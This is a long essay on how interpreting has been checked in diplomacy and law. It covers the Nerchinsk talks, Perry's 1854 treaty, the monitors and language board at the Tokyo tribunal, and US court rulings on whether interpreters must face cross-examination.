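In August 1689, Russian and Qing envoys met at Nerchinsk, in eastern Siberia, to settle the border between their empires. The Qing envoys brought two Jesuits from the court in Beijing, Tomás Pereira and Jean-François Gerbillon, who interpreted between Manchu and Latin. A Pole, Andrei Belobotskii, interpreted between Latin and Russian. Languagehat's *More from Bobrick* quotes Benson Bobrick, who says that the Russians used Belobotskii only as a formality, because their chief envoy, Fyodor Golovin, was fluent in Latin.

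Golovin could therefore check half of the chain. He could hear whether Belobotskii's Latin matched his own Russian, and he could understand the Jesuits' Latin, but he couldn't tell what the Jesuits said to the Qing envoys in Manchu. The envoys were worse off, because they couldn't check anything said in Latin.

The Jesuits had reasons to please both governments. They needed the Kangxi emperor's goodwill to keep their mission in China, and they wanted Russia to let missionaries travel there overland. According to Liu's (柳, 2020) study of their part in the talks, *中俄尼布楚談判與經由澳門入京的北京耶穌會教士*, they told the Russians that they hoped for the tsar's favor and would urge the Qing envoys to make peace. But they asked the Russians not to speak to them much in front of the Qing officials, who already suspected them. Golovin suspected them too, and after the first day he believed that they were preventing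 the envoys from making concessions and were even distorting his words.

Later the Jesuits told Golovin that the border in the Mongol lands should follow the Selenga River. He asked whether the envoys had told them to say this or whether it was their own idea. They replied that they were the envoys' colleagues and that the emperor had given them equal responsibility. This did not answer his question, and in Latin he could put it to the envoys only through the Jesuits. Having two Jesuits did not help, since both belonged to the same order and wanted the same things.

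Mongolian offered a way around them. *Language Translation and the Treaty of Nerchinsk* (Chia, 2025) explains that the two empires had corresponded in Mongolian before they turned to Latin. Dudgeon's *Russian Ecclesiastical Mission* reports that in 1684 the emperor sent the Russian garrison at Albazin an edict in Mongolian and Manchu with a Russian translation. If anyone in the garrison read Mongolian, they could have checked the translation against the Mongolian text.

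When the talks at Nerchinsk broke down, the Russians asked to continue in Mongolian so that the Jesuits could not collude. The Qing side took this as an insult and prepared to go home, according to The China Project's *The ‘near miracle’ that was China’s first modern treaty* (2023). A Mongolian interpreter could have asked the envoys directly about the Selenga. But the Russians wanted to replace Latin with Mongolian, which would have lost them the benefit of Golovin's own knowledge of Latin. They would have done better to repeat the main demands in both languages and compare the answers. That would also have been easier to present as a precaution rather than an accusation, though the Qing envoys might have taken offense anyway.

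Latin remained the bridge language in the written treaty. According to Chia, both sides treated the Latin text as the agreed version, the Qing side wrote its own version in Manchu, translators later made a Chinese text from the Manchu, and there was no treaty text in Mongolian. Chia's account draws on both Qing and Russian archives and is more convincing than those of the China Project, which lists Mongolian and Chinese among the treaty's languages, and von Collani (2024), who also lists Chinese in *Jesuits as Diplomats in the Service of Chinese Emperors*. In 1690 the Qing put up a monument on the border with an inscription in Manchu, Chinese, Mongolian and Latin, which may have added to the confusion.

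Golovin could compare the Latin treaty with the Russian version. The Qing envoys could read the Manchu version but not the Latin, which they had accepted as authoritative. Apart from the Jesuits, whose work needed checking, probably nobody at Nerchinsk could have compared the Latin with the Manchu. The border still held for nearly two hundred years, probably because both governments needed peace there more than any particular wording.

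### Perry in Japan, 1854

When Commodore Matthew Perry negotiated with Japan in March 1854, both sides had people who could use two bridge languages, Dutch and written Chinese. Anton Portman, Perry's Dutch-language interpreter, dealt with Moriyama Einosuke, one of the Japanese interpreters who had learned Dutch for the trade at Nagasaki. Samuel Wells Williams, an American missionary who had lived in China, handled the written Chinese. Educated Japanese could read it, including the chief Japanese negotiator, Hayashi Akira, a Confucian scholar.

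The treaty of March 31 nevertheless meant different things in English and Japanese. The English text allowed the United States to appoint a consul at the port of Shimoda after eighteen months, "provided that either of the two Governments deem such arrangement necessary." The Japanese text required both governments to find it necessary, which gave the shogun's government a veto.

Portman and Williams could compare the English text with the Dutch and Chinese versions, and Moriyama and his colleagues could compare those versions with the Japanese. But no American could read Japanese well enough to approve a treaty in it, and Moriyama's English was limited, so nobody could reliably compare the English and Japanese texts, which mattered most.

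That doesn't quite explain how the difference survived. An American interpreter could have caught it if "either" became "both" between the English and one of the bridge texts, and a Japanese interpreter could have if the change came between a bridge text and the Japanese. Either the interpreters did not compare the clause carefully, or somebody noticed and kept quiet. Hayashi's side had resisted having a consul at all, and the Japanese wording made the treaty easier to defend at home. The Americans had what they wanted in English and little reason to reopen the point.

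The way the treaty was signed also helped hide the problem. The Japanese negotiators would not sign a text in a foreign language, so Perry signed the English version and they signed the Japanese one. Each government then had a text that it could read and liked. The difference emerged in August 1856, when the first American consul, Townsend Harris, arrived at Shimoda and local officials objected that a consul could come only if both governments wanted one. Harris refused to leave, and they eventually let him stay. The treaty he negotiated in 1858 made the Dutch version the original, which gave both sides one text that their own interpreters could read.

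### The costs of extra interpreters

Extra interpreters add the most time when they work consecutively. A two-minute statement takes about four minutes with one interpreter and six with a chain of two. A second chain would bring it to ten, not counting time to discuss any disagreement between the two versions. In simultaneous relay, each link adds only a few seconds, but the last listeners hear a question after others have begun to answer it. Two separate chains of two need four interpreters, or eight if the session is long enough that each needs a partner, and in confidential talks all of them would know what the principals said.

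Responsibility is also harder to assign. A Finnish delegate who hears the wrong fishing quota will probably blame the Finnish interpreter, who may have repeated the pivot's English exactly. In a booth, the interpreter may assume that a partner who writes nothing down has noticed no errors, when the partner was looking up a term. Separate recordings of the original speech and each interpreter can later show where an error began. Golovin had no such record, so he could not tell whether an unwelcome demand came from the envoys or from the Jesuits.

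Negotiators can avoid most of the delay by sending only the important terms through the second route. They need to ask about a case in which the possible meanings lead to different results. Perry's interpreters could have asked, in Dutch and again in Chinese, whether the United States might send a consul if Japan objected. The answer was yes under the English text and no under the Japanese.

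## What do bilingual monitors catch?

In 1854 nobody had the job of comparing Perry's English treaty with the Japanese one. Monitors are assigned to make this kind of comparison, and they can correct the interpreter while the speakers are still there. The Nuremberg and Tokyo trials after the Second World War both used monitors but gave them different work. Court reporters in Tokyo transcribed the testimony in English and Japanese, so researchers have been able to count what the monitors caught and missed.

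### Nuremberg

The Nuremberg trial (1945–1946) ran in English, French, Russian and German. The interpreters worked simultaneously, twelve at a time, three at each language desk. Gaiba's *Interpretation at the Nuremberg Trial* records that André Kaminker, the chief interpreter of the French delegation, objected before the trial that speakers could not check a simultaneous rendering as they could a consecutive one. The monitors only partly met this objection. They were supposed to check accuracy, but they also had to slow down fast speakers and ask for a recess when an interpreter was failing. Tusa and Tusa's *The Nuremberg Trial* describes the monitor sitting outside the booth, supplying the interpreters with documents and pressing red and yellow buttons to control the speakers' pace.

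When the Tokyo tribunal asked for advice in August 1946, Nuremberg replied that it had one monitor on duty with the twelve interpreters. Three interpreters were always speaking at once, each into a different language, so the monitor could follow at most one rendering properly. If he had interrupted to correct it, the listeners would have missed the next sentence.

The more thorough check came later, when staff compared the sound recording of the interpreters with the court reporters' shorthand each day and settled any differences. If a change affected the defense, they asked its lawyers for permission first. Sometimes the interpreters made the comparison themselves. Takeda (2007), in *Sociopolitical Aspects of Interpreting at the International Military Tribunal*, concludes from this that Nuremberg's monitoring was meant to make a new technique run smoothly, not to police the interpreters.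 The daily comparison corrected the written record, but it came too late to help a witness who had already answered a badly translated question.

### How the Tokyo system worked

The Tokyo trial (1946–1948) had the same equipment as Nuremberg, but the tribunal decided that nobody could interpret simultaneously between English and Japanese. The interpreters worked consecutively instead, so the monitor, who sat beside them in the booth, could speak in the pauses. The interpreters were Japanese nationals, and the four monitors were Japanese Americans who had spent part of their childhood in Japan. A Language Arbitration Board ranked above them, and the tribunal, the prosecution and the defense each appointed one of its members. The tribunal's member, a US Army officer called the language arbiter, announced the board's rulings in court.

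All three levels dealt with a sentence spoken by Sadao Araki, a former army minister, on September 11, 1947. Araki said that Japan, where people were already being urged to go barefoot to save materials, could not endure things that went on for ten or twenty years. The interpreter rendered this as "a long protracted war," then corrected "war" to "an affair." The prosecutors were accusing Araki of planning aggressive war, so it mattered whether he had spoken of a long war or only of hard times. The monitor, David Akira Itami, told the court to strike out "war." Sir William Webb, the tribunal's Australian president, asked whether Araki had used the word at any time, and Itami said no. The next day the arbiter read the board's version into the record: "it would be impossible to endure for a long period." The board had also removed "affair," which Itami had kept.

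### Why Tokyo used Japanese interpreters and American monitors

In late 1945 and early 1946, American military courts in Manila tried two Japanese generals, Tomoyuki Yamashita and then Masaharu Homma. Three officers the army had appointed as interpreters refused to take the oath because they did not think their spoken Japanese was good enough. On the day before Yamashita's trial, headquarters asked why nobody had found competent interpreters in time "to prevent this outrageous failure."

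The interpreters who did serve were not much better. Frank Reel, one of Yamashita's lawyers, wrote that the Japanese American soldiers could manage only "kindergarten" Japanese and that the naval and marine officers constantly needed dictionaries. Sueo Ito, one of those soldiers, later agreed. He had learned only military Japanese, in a nine-month course, and struggled with legal language. The best interpreter present was probably Masakatsu Hamamoto, a Harvard graduate who had interpreted for the Japanese army. As a prisoner of war he could not interpret for the court, but it let him sit beside Yamashita and whisper the proceedings to him in Japanese. Yamashita had to testify through one of the soldiers, whom he warned beforehand to listen "with the brain as well as with the ear."

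The Tokyo tribunal began testing Japanese interpreter candidates within weeks of Yamashita's death sentence. Many of those it hired were diplomats, and one had served in the Japanese army. The 28 defendants included three foreign ministers and 17 military leaders, so some interpreters worked at a trial where their former superiors could be sentenced to death.

Takeda argues that the tribunal needed these men's skill but doubted their impartiality, so it put Americans over them. She says which of her claims rest on documents and which are inferences.

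| Point | Takeda's evidence |
|---|---|
| The army's interpreters failed in Manila | Military messages, Reel's book and an interview with Ito |
| The officials who drew up Tokyo's procedures knew about it | Military correspondence |
| Manila led the tribunal to hire Japanese nationals | Inferred from the timing; she found no document that says so |
| Doubts about loyalty led it to add monitors | Later interviews with two interpreters; she found no document |
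| The arbiter was also there to watch the monitors | Inferred from the army's wartime suspicion of Japanese Americans |

The two interpreters, Takashi Oka and Masakazu Shimada, were in a good position to know how the Americans treated them, but they had not taken part in the decision. Oka said the monitoring was "a political matter" and had nothing to do with interpreting. Shimada noted that only the monitors were allowed to read out prepared texts such as the judgment, so no Japanese interpreter ever had to say "Tojo, death by hanging!" This fits Takeda's explanation well, since reading a finished translation aloud takes little skill and the tribunal's best linguists were Japanese.

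However, the one American report Takeda quotes on the need for monitors gives a different reason. In it, a lieutenant colonel wrote that Japanese interpreters were unsatisfactory unless monitored because they did not know enough English. The tribunal may well have had both worries. According to the judgment, the tribunal set up the arbiter's board because experts in both languages often disagreed about the right paraphrase. That would explain the board without any suspicion of the monitors, but not why an army officer had to head it. Takeda suggests that having an officer in charge of it helped to show that the US military was in control. She also notes that the tribunal's plans reserved senior posts for officers of a certain rank, which few Japanese Americans had been allowed to reach.

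### What the monitors caught during Tojo's testimony

Hideki Tojo, Japan's prime minister for most of the war, testified in nine half-day sessions between December 30, 1947, and January 7, 1948. Watanabe, who went through the transcripts in both languages, gives these figures in *Interpretation at the Tokyo War Crimes Tribunal*.

| | Into Japanese | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Renderings | 1,178 | 845 |
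| Monitors' interjections | 161 | 35 |
| – to correct an error | 60 | 11 |
| – to make a rendering clearer or more natural | 81 | 6 |
| – to explain, confirm or give instructions | 18 | 18 |
| – mistakes by the monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Errors the monitors left uncorrected | 34 | 27 |

The monitors interjected after about one in seven renderings into Japanese, but only one in 24 into English. Most of the interjections did not correct errors. The monitors corrected 60 of the 94 errors that Watanabe found in the renderings into Japanese (64 percent), but only 11 of the 38 in those into English (29 percent). The English rate looks much worse, since most of the judges followed the case in English.

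However, the transcripts leave out the monitors' whispers. Takeda listened to the surviving film sound, which covers about a fifth of Tojo's testimony, and heard monitors quietly prompting the interpreters in Japanese. Every time an interpreter on the film appeared to correct his own English, a monitor had just prompted him. Watanabe counted 53 interventions by the interpreters themselves in their English renderings, and about 43 of these corrected errors. If monitors prompted all 43, they caught 54 of the 81 errors in the English renderings, or 67 percent, which is about the same as for the Japanese renderings. The film covers too little of the testimony to prove this, but it suggests that monitors were as attentive to the English renderings and just corrected them more quietly.

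The catch rate also depends on who decides what counts as an error. In the same nine sessions, Takeda classed 48 interjections into Japanese as corrections, while Watanabe classed 60. Neither could count an error they failed to recognize.

### Four interjections

On January 6 the chief prosecutor, Joseph Keenan, asked Tojo to confirm that the emperor had told him "on repeated occasions" that he was a man of peace. The interpreter left out those three words, and the monitor, Sho Onodera, added in Japanese that the emperor had said so repeatedly. A week earlier Tojo had told the court that no Japanese subject would go against the emperor's will, which suggested that the emperor was responsible for the war. General MacArthur, who ran the occupation, did not want the emperor prosecuted, and Keenan was trying to counter that testimony. Without Onodera's addition, Tojo would have said yes to a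 weaker question than the one the judges had heard in English. Takeda says it is impossible to tell whether Onodera saw why the words mattered or was simply doing his job.

Monitoring went less well on the morning of January 2, when the monitor was Lanny Miyamoto, the youngest of the four. Keenan asked whether an earlier cabinet had failed to take advantage of "the turn of events" in the European war. The interpreter translated this correctly. Miyamoto said he would modify it a little, replaced "developments" with "turning point," and produced a sentence in which the cabinet both did and did not make use of the situation. Tojo replied that the view was one-sided, and Keenan went on. The interpreter said nothing then, but when Miyamoto made the same substitution later that morning, the interpreter put his own word back. Takeda found no other case in Tojo's testimony of an interpreter openly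 correcting a monitor.

In the same session Keenan introduced a figure for Japanese soldiers killed as "not at all unimportant." The interpreter called the figure unimportant and gave it as 19,250 instead of 109,250. Miyamoto noticed neither mistake. A Japanese-speaking colleague of Keenan's caught the wrong word but not the wrong number. Miyamoto did catch a serious error at once that morning, when an interpreter had Webb saying that aggressive war was a crime, when Webb had said it was not.

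A monitor can also change the testimony by explaining too much. On December 31 Keenan asked whether Tojo had advocated peace terms with China in 1941 while a huge Japanese army was occupying much of the country. Tojo twice asked for a clearer question. Onodera rephrased it and added the words "in such a contradictory situation." Tojo answered that there was nothing contradictory about it, which the interpreter translated as "There is no inconsistency in the situation." Keenan probably did want to suggest a contradiction, but he had not said so, and the judges heard Tojo deny something that nobody had put to him in English.

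Watanabe sees this kind of rewording as a service to the accused, while Takeda thinks that many of the rewordings improved nothing. Some of Watanabe's examples support her. When Keenan asked whether something was "a safe assumption," the interpreter used the Japanese word for "free from danger," and Itami replaced the phrase with a natural way of asking whether it was correct. A principal who knows neither language can't tell which rewordings are improvements. To him, each one sounds like the monitor correcting another mistake by the interpreter.

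### Who checked the monitors?

The board could overrule a monitor, but its head, the arbiter, did not always know enough Japanese to follow him. The first arbiter, Major Lardner Moore, was the son of missionaries in Osaka and spoke fluent Japanese. Captain Edward Kraft, who replaced him in September 1947, had studied elementary Japanese for one year at the army's language school. A translator at the trial called Kraft a figurehead. The chief of the Language Section did not know Japanese well either. Takeda observes that during Tojo's testimony, the higher a man's position in the interpreting system, the weaker his second language was.

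This caused trouble over an intercepted telegram from before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Japanese original used the word *taian*, which Itami explained as a proposal made in answer to another. The Americans who intercepted it had translated the word as "counterproposal," which was then translated back into Japanese in court as *hantai teian*, a much more hostile phrase. When Tojo objected, Kraft ruled that the word in question was *hantai teian*, which was not in the telegram, and that "counterproposal" was correct. He then changed this to "opposing proposal," which was no better. The court moved on without settling the point.

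Knowing Japanese did not make Moore reliable on everything. When a lawyer asked about an answer that Puyi, the former emperor of Manchuria, had given in Chinese, Moore responded as arbiter, although he did not know Chinese. When the chief prosecutor challenged him, Moore said he had thirty years' experience of questioning "orientals," who would dodge the issue when pressed. Webb made him withdraw the remark.

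The interpreters could judge the monitors better than anyone else in the building, but they were not supposed to speak for themselves. Shimada compared the interpreter to a racehorse and the monitor to a jockey. He thought only Itami was good enough to correct interpreters, and he and Oka both found Miyamoto's Japanese weak. Both had reason to resent being supervised, but Takeda's counts for Tojo's testimony partly support their criticism.

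| Monitor | Years of school in Japan | Errors corrected per session | Renderings reworded per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itami | 15 | 4.3 | 5 |
| Onodera | 7 | 5.8 | 8 |
| Miyamoto | 5 | 6.0 | 15 |

These figures are for renderings into Japanese. A man with a limited vocabulary may well object to correct words that he would not have chosen. Takeda also suggests that Miyamoto wanted to look useful to superiors who could not understand him. But he worked in only two of the nine sessions. In nine earlier sessions with other witnesses, which Takeda also studied, Miyamoto reworded seven renderings a session, compared with Onodera's eight.

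Those earlier sessions also cast doubt on her suggestion that the monitors felt free to help Tojo because nobody above them knew enough Japanese to notice. Moore was still the arbiter then and could understand everything they said, yet they explained and rephrased in much the same way. Perhaps they thought it was part of their job.

The board worked best when someone in court knew enough to object to a translation. Keenan once quoted a diary entry saying that the war minister had "secretly recommended" Tojo to the emperor as his successor, which sounded like a conspiracy. Itami pointed out to Tojo that the Japanese original said *naiso*. Tojo told the court there was nothing secret about *naiso*, and the board changed the translation to "informal recommendation." Tojo said this was not quite right but much better.

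By May 1948 the board had made 433 corrections, most of them to written exhibits, but some came very late. In August 1946 a defense lawyer objected that a document referred to a plan to take Puyi's wife away, not to "abduct" her. The court entered the correction sixteen months later.

One error stayed in the judgment. A translator had rendered "Cabinet Councillor," one of former prime minister Koki Hirota's titles, as "Supreme War Councillor." The Dutch judge, Bert Röling, noticed that a document did not fit with the others and sent it to the board, which found the translation was wrong. But his colleagues refused to use the correct version because the court had admitted the wrong one as evidence. Röling called this "utter nonsense." Hirota was the only civilian the tribunal sentenced to death, and Röling thought the error might have influenced the sentence, though he did not know whether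 the majority had relied on it.

### Was it worth it?

Watanabe treats the interpreter and the monitor as a single unit and finds the quality of the interpreting in Tojo's sessions "fairly good." She considers the remaining errors minor and believes that the monitors worked hard to give Tojo a fair trial. Takeda replies in effect that accuracy was not the main purpose. She borrows an idea from the translation scholar André Lefevere to argue that in some political settings people care more about trusting the translator than about the quality of the translation.

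Both may be right, because a court can appoint monitors out of distrust for its interpreters and still get better interpreting. At Tokyo the monitors caught roughly two errors in three. But Watanabe's evidence comes from the most closely watched testimony of the trial, by which time the interpreters had had more than a year and a half of practice. In May 1946 Webb was telling speakers to keep reading while the interpreters summarized, so a monitor had little chance of restoring what the interpreters left out.

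Nobody has shown that the monitors caught a disloyal interpreter. Takeda found no sign of deliberate mistranslation at the trial. The monitors may have deterred it, or the interpreters may never have considered it. The interpreters took care to get all of Tojo's answers into English, and once told Keenan that Tojo had not finished speaking, but a fair-minded interpreter would do that for any witness.

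It is easy to exaggerate how much time the monitors added. According to the judgment, the need to translate every word spoken in court "has at least doubled the length of the proceedings." That estimate covers all consecutive interpreting, including disputes over language, and most of the delay would have occurred without monitors. Nobody measured the monitors' share. The transcripts of Tojo's testimony contain 196 interjections in nine sessions, or about 22 a session. If each took ten seconds, they took less than four minutes of each morning or afternoon session. Arguments about language could take far longer. The tribunal lost two days to a dispute over whether a French prosecutor could address the court in French.

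### Listeners who do not say that they know the language

The Tokyo interpreters always knew that a monitor was listening. A principal may prefer to bring someone who understands both languages but does not say so. In Genesis, Joseph's brothers sell him into slavery. Years later, when he is governor of Egypt, they come to buy grain and do not recognize him. He speaks to them through an interpreter, so they assume that he cannot understand them and talk in front of him about their guilt. Joseph could also have checked every word of the interpreting, but correcting the interpreter even once would have revealed that he understood his brothers, and he would no longer have heard what they said to each other.

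At Yamashita's trial in Manila, some newspaper reporters in the courtroom noticed mistakes in the interpreting and pointed them out. They had no official role in checking the interpreters, who may not have known that anyone in the press seats could judge their work. Correction was slow because the court had to call the reporters as witnesses to explain what they thought was wrong, and by then the trial had moved on.

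At Nuremberg, Hermann Göring listened to the German interpreting but also understood English well, and he didn't hide it. The American prosecutor, Robert Jackson, complained that Göring was preparing his answers while the interpreters were still translating the questions. Göring also objected that the German was inaudible or inadequate, which forced Jackson to repeat long questions. Sometimes Göring said that the translation was inadequate but that he could answer anyway.

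Göring's best-known objection concerned a 1935 document that Jackson offered as proof of a plan to liberate the Rhineland, which German troops were then forbidden to enter. Göring said that *Freimachung des Rheins* meant clearing the river Rhine, and Jackson had to withdraw the document. According to Gaiba, the translation had said "liberation of the Rhine," and Jackson or someone on his staff had confused the river with the region. She adds that the phrase was the only one in quotation marks in a list of routine-looking preparations, so it may have had a second meaning. Göring had found a real mistake, but he had no reason to mention a possible second meaning or any error that helped him.

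A principal who keeps his monitor secret can learn more about how the interpreter behaves, but prevents fewer errors. Suppose a company sends two people to negotiate a price, and introduces one of them, who knows the other side's language, as an accountant. If the interpreter slants an offer, the accountant notices. The accountant also learns how the interpreter behaves when he thinks nobody can check him, which an open monitor can't find out. But the interpreter takes no extra care, and the accountant can't correct him aloud without giving himself away. If the accountant waits for a break, his colleague may already have accepted the wrong terms. He can pass a note, and his colleague can ask for the figure again as if he hadn't heard it, but this will look odd if it happens often. If the other side finds out that the accountant understands its language, it may resent the deception and wonder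 what else he has overheard.

Secrecy gains almost nothing when the interpreter is honest but weak, and an open monitor can correct his mistakes at once. Secrecy is more useful when the principal suspects the interpreter of lying, since an open monitor would only make him interpret honestly that day. The principal can also announce that someone on his side understands the language without saying who it is. The interpreter then has to be careful in front of everyone, but the other side will also stop talking freely. At Tokyo, by contrast, everyone knew who Captain Kraft was, and the monitors could probably tell how little Japanese he understood.

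## How can interpreted testimony be challenged in court?

The Tokyo tribunal appointed its own monitors and a board to settle arguments about translation, but most courts have neither. A party must usually notice an interpreter's mistake itself, often with the help of a check interpreter it has hired, and then persuade a judge that the interpretation was wrong. If nobody objects, the mistake goes into the record as what the witness said.

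### The two interpreters in Queen Caroline's case

In 1820 the British government tried to dissolve George IV's marriage to Queen Caroline by act of Parliament. The House of Lords heard evidence that she had committed adultery in Italy with Bartolomeo Pergami, who ran her household. Many of the witnesses were Italian servants, who testified through an interpreter, the Marchese di Spineto. Morris writes in *Nobs and Yobs* that representatives of the Foreign Office and the Treasury had engaged Spineto. The Lords therefore swore in a second interpreter, Benetto Cohen, on the Queen's behalf.

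Teodoro Majocchi, a former servant, answered "non mi ricordo" so often under cross-examination that the phrase became a national joke. In Hansard's *HL Deb 22 August 1820 vol 2 cc837-69*, Spineto translates one of Majocchi's answers as "I do not know; I do not remember." The Queen's lawyer, Henry Brougham, wanted only "I do not remember." The difference mattered because a servant may honestly not know where someone slept, but repeated claims of forgetting may suggest he is hiding something. Spineto replied that the phrase had several meanings and invited Cohen to correct him. Cohen said it meant "I do not remember," and that "I do not know" would be "non so." Spineto then got permission to ask Majocchi what he had meant, and Majocchi said he did not recollect having seen it.

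An objection could also make the interpreting worse. Majocchi said he remembered a certain evening, and Spineto translated this as "I remember it too well," which sounded like a hint of scandal. When asked about it, Spineto explained that he would have said "very well" but had understood Brougham to insist the day before that the word meant "too." Brougham said Spineto had misunderstood him.

The next day, the two sides argued over an answer in the minutes, which recorded Majocchi as saying that the other members of the household slept in rooms "separated" from the princess's (Hansard, *HL Deb 23 August 1820 vol 2 cc869-907*). Brougham said the Italian word had been "lontano," meaning far off. The solicitor general, who was presenting the case against the Queen, objected to changing an answer that the shorthand writer had taken down and everyone had accepted. The Lords told Spineto to be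 as precise as possible. Later that day, they told Cohen they expected him to interrupt whenever he thought Spineto was wrong.

Cohen sometimes supported Spineto, even when it didn't obviously help the Queen. Another witness said he had seen her sitting with Pergami at "about one or half-past one." Spineto explained that Italians counted the hours from about half an hour after sunset, so in late August the witness would have meant about half past nine in the evening. A check of the words alone would have missed this difference. The solicitor general doubted that people in Lombardy counted the hours this way, but Cohen said that he had been born there and that they did.

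According to Morris, the two interpreters relieved each other when they grew tired. By October 9, Brougham was questioning one of the Queen's own witnesses through Spineto (Hansard, *HL Deb 09 October 1820 vol 3 cc433-56*). The defense may have come to trust Spineto, or it may no longer have mattered who interpreted as long as Cohen was listening. The government dropped the bill in November because its majority in the Lords had shrunk to nine.

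Morris argues that courts have long arranged checks on interpreters for important people and neglected everyone else. At a murder trial in 1682, a Swedish count asked for two or three interpreters to avoid mistakes, and the judge agreed. When a captain on trial with him asked for a French interpreter, the judge asked whether he didn't understand English.

### Check interpreters at American depositions

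In American civil cases, lawyers question witnesses under oath before the trial in a deposition, usually held in an office with no judge present. The side that arranges the deposition normally supplies the official interpreter, and the other side may bring a check interpreter. A court reporter types what people say, but *What To Do If*, from the court-reporting firm Veritext, quotes a reporter who says she can take down answers only in English. The transcript therefore contains the interpreter's words, not the witness's original answer.

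Suppose a lawyer asks a driver in English whether he checked the brakes. He answers "Creo que sí" ("I think so"), and the interpreter says "Yes." The check interpreter tells her lawyer, who should object before the next question. The official interpreter may agree and correct the answer aloud, or the lawyers may ask the driver to repeat it. If the interpreters still disagree, the reporter takes down both English versions and the questioning continues. A judge decides between them later if the answer matters. Under the federal rules, a party who doesn't object to a mistake that could have been corrected on the spot generally loses the right to complain about it.

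The witness may also be able to correct the transcript after the deposition. Under the federal rules, he has 30 days to list changes on an errata sheet and explain them, if he or a party asked for this before the deposition ended. Kaplan Interpreting (2025), a company that supplies interpreters, recommends recording the deposition and having a check interpreter compare the original testimony with the transcript. The company has an interest in selling this service, but the advice makes sense, because without a recording the witness can offer only his memory of what he said, and the other side will suspect him of improving his answers.

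ACC, an association of in-house lawyers, says neither way of handling a disputed interpretation works well. Settling it at once interrupts the questioning, while noting the objection and moving on leaves two versions in the record. In *Malpico v. Newman Machine Co.*, several interpreters disagreed so often that the transcript became confusing, and the court allowed only the official interpreter to interpret on the record.

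A lawyer can also use objections to waste time. Federal rules normally limit a deposition to seven hours, and twenty disputes of six minutes each would use up two of those hours. A judge can grant more time, but the lawyer asking the questions has to apply for it and show that the objections impeded the questioning.

Coaching is harder to prove. Suppose the driver said a plain yes, and his lawyer objects that the interpreter should have said "I think so." The driver then knows which answer his lawyer prefers and can give it if someone repeats the question. To prevent this, the lawyer should say only that he objects to the interpretation, and the driver should repeat his answer before anyone suggests a wording. If the lawyers need to argue about a word, the driver can wait outside.

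During a trial, the judge can rule immediately on an objection to the interpreting. Loyola University New Orleans' *The Role of Interpreters in the Courts*, part of a manual for Louisiana lawyers, advises raising the problem privately with the judge first and then, if necessary, objecting on the record with clear reasons. But a lawyer who doesn't speak the witness's language may not notice errors. Loyola's *Challenging Interpreter Competence* advises hiring a second interpreter to monitor the court's interpreter or, failing that, asking for an audio recording.

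### When is the interpreter a witness?

Nobody can object in time if the interpreting took place in a police interview months before the trial. Typically, an officer who doesn't speak the suspect's language questions him through an interpreter, often by telephone. At the trial, the officer tells the jury in English what the suspect said. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives a defendant the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him," which includes questioning them. The prosecution may therefore have to call the interpreter if the English words count as the interpreter's, but not if they count as the defendant's own, because he has no right to confront himself.

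Many American courts have long treated the interpreter as a "language conduit," whose words count as the speaker's. Xu (2014), in *Confrontation and the Law of Evidence*, illustrates this practice with an influential 1983 drug case, *United States v. Da Silva*. The court treated the interpreter as the defendant's agent, so the jury could hear the translated statements despite the rule against hearsay, which restricts secondhand evidence.

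In *United States v. Nazemian* (1991), the federal appeals court for the western states, known as the Ninth Circuit, applied the same reasoning to the right of confrontation. If the interpreter was only a conduit, it held, the defendant and the interpreter are "identical for testimonial purposes." To decide this, judges consider four things:

- which side supplied the interpreter
- whether the interpreter had a motive to mislead
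- how qualified the interpreter was
- whether later events fit the translated statements

The Supreme Court changed the law of confrontation in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004). Until then, a judge could admit an absent witness's statement if it seemed reliable. Under *Crawford*, the defendant must have a chance to question anyone who made a statement for use in a prosecution, however reliable the statement seems. Most of the *Nazemian* factors concern reliability, so lawyers began to argue that *Crawford* had overturned *Nazemian*.

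The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, accepted a similar argument in 2013. Manoucheka Charles, a Haitian who spoke Creole, had arrived in Miami with a travel document that the government's database listed as someone else's. The only disputed question was whether she knew it was fraudulent, and the only evidence was an officer's account of what a telephone interpreter had told him. According to the officer, the interpreter said Charles had noticed on the plane that the document was "illegal" because it "didn't fit her profile." Barkett (2013), in *United States v. Charles*, wrote for the court that the officer had heard only the interpreter's English, so Charles had the right to question the interpreter. Her lawyer could then have asked which Creole words she had used and what else they might mean.

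Barkett relied on Supreme Court rulings about laboratory reports. She reasoned that if an analyst who reports a number from a machine must be available for questioning, an interpreter must be too, because an interpreter has to decide what a speaker means. Charles still lost because her lawyer had not objected at the trial and no earlier ruling had made the error obvious. A second judge, Stanley Marcus, agreed that Charles should lose but thought the court should have left open whether interpreters must be available for questioning.

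The Ninth Circuit followed *Nazemian* in *United States v. Ye*. Aifang Ye, a Chinese citizen, was convicted over a false passport application for her baby, in which her brother-in-law had posed as the father. Both had made statements to federal agents through telephone interpreters who did not testify. Friedland (2015) wrote that the court was bound by its earlier rulings and that the interpreters had been conduits. The government had supplied the interpreters, which counted in Ye's favor, but they were native speakers with professional training, and Ye had later helped the agents as she had promised in the interview.

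The agents had also tested the interpreting by deliberately putting mistakes in the statements as the interpreters read them back line by line. Ye and her brother-in-law corrected every mistake. The test was good evidence that the interpreters were passing sentences on in both directions, but it would not catch an interpreter who made the same mistake both ways. Suppose the brother-in-law used a Mandarin word for "signed on his behalf," and the interpreter took it to mean "forged." When the agents read "forged" back, the interpreter would use the same Mandarin word, and the brother-in-law would confirm it.

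The word "forged" appeared in the brother-in-law's translated statement, and Ye argued that the brother-in-law would not have chosen it. Friedland replied that there was no way to know whether he had, and gave the argument little weight. Ye lost the point because nobody could recover the original Mandarin. Ross's comment on *Charles* gives a similar example, in which a suspect says that his car was "loaded," which might mean with drugs or with ordinary goods.

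State courts have also disagreed. In 2016 a Maryland appeals court held in *Taylor v. State* that *Nazemian* could not be reconciled with *Crawford*, and that the defendant had a right to confront the interpreter. That year the highest court in Massachusetts, in *Commonwealth v. AdonSoto*, adopted the Ninth Circuit's factors from *United States v. Orm Hieng* (2012).

In 2019, the Minnesota Supreme Court went further than the Ninth Circuit. Cesar Lopez-Ramos had admitted through a telephone interpreter to having sex with a 12-year-old girl, but denied it at trial. In *State v. Lopez-Ramos*, Gildea (2019) wrote for the majority that an interpreter adds no content and resembles a court reporter, and that a machine or a dictionary could do the same work. On this view, the right of confrontation doesn't apply to the interpreter. A defendant who doubts the interpreting can argue that the prosecution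 hasn't shown that the evidence is what the prosecution claims it is. Three of the seven justices dissented.

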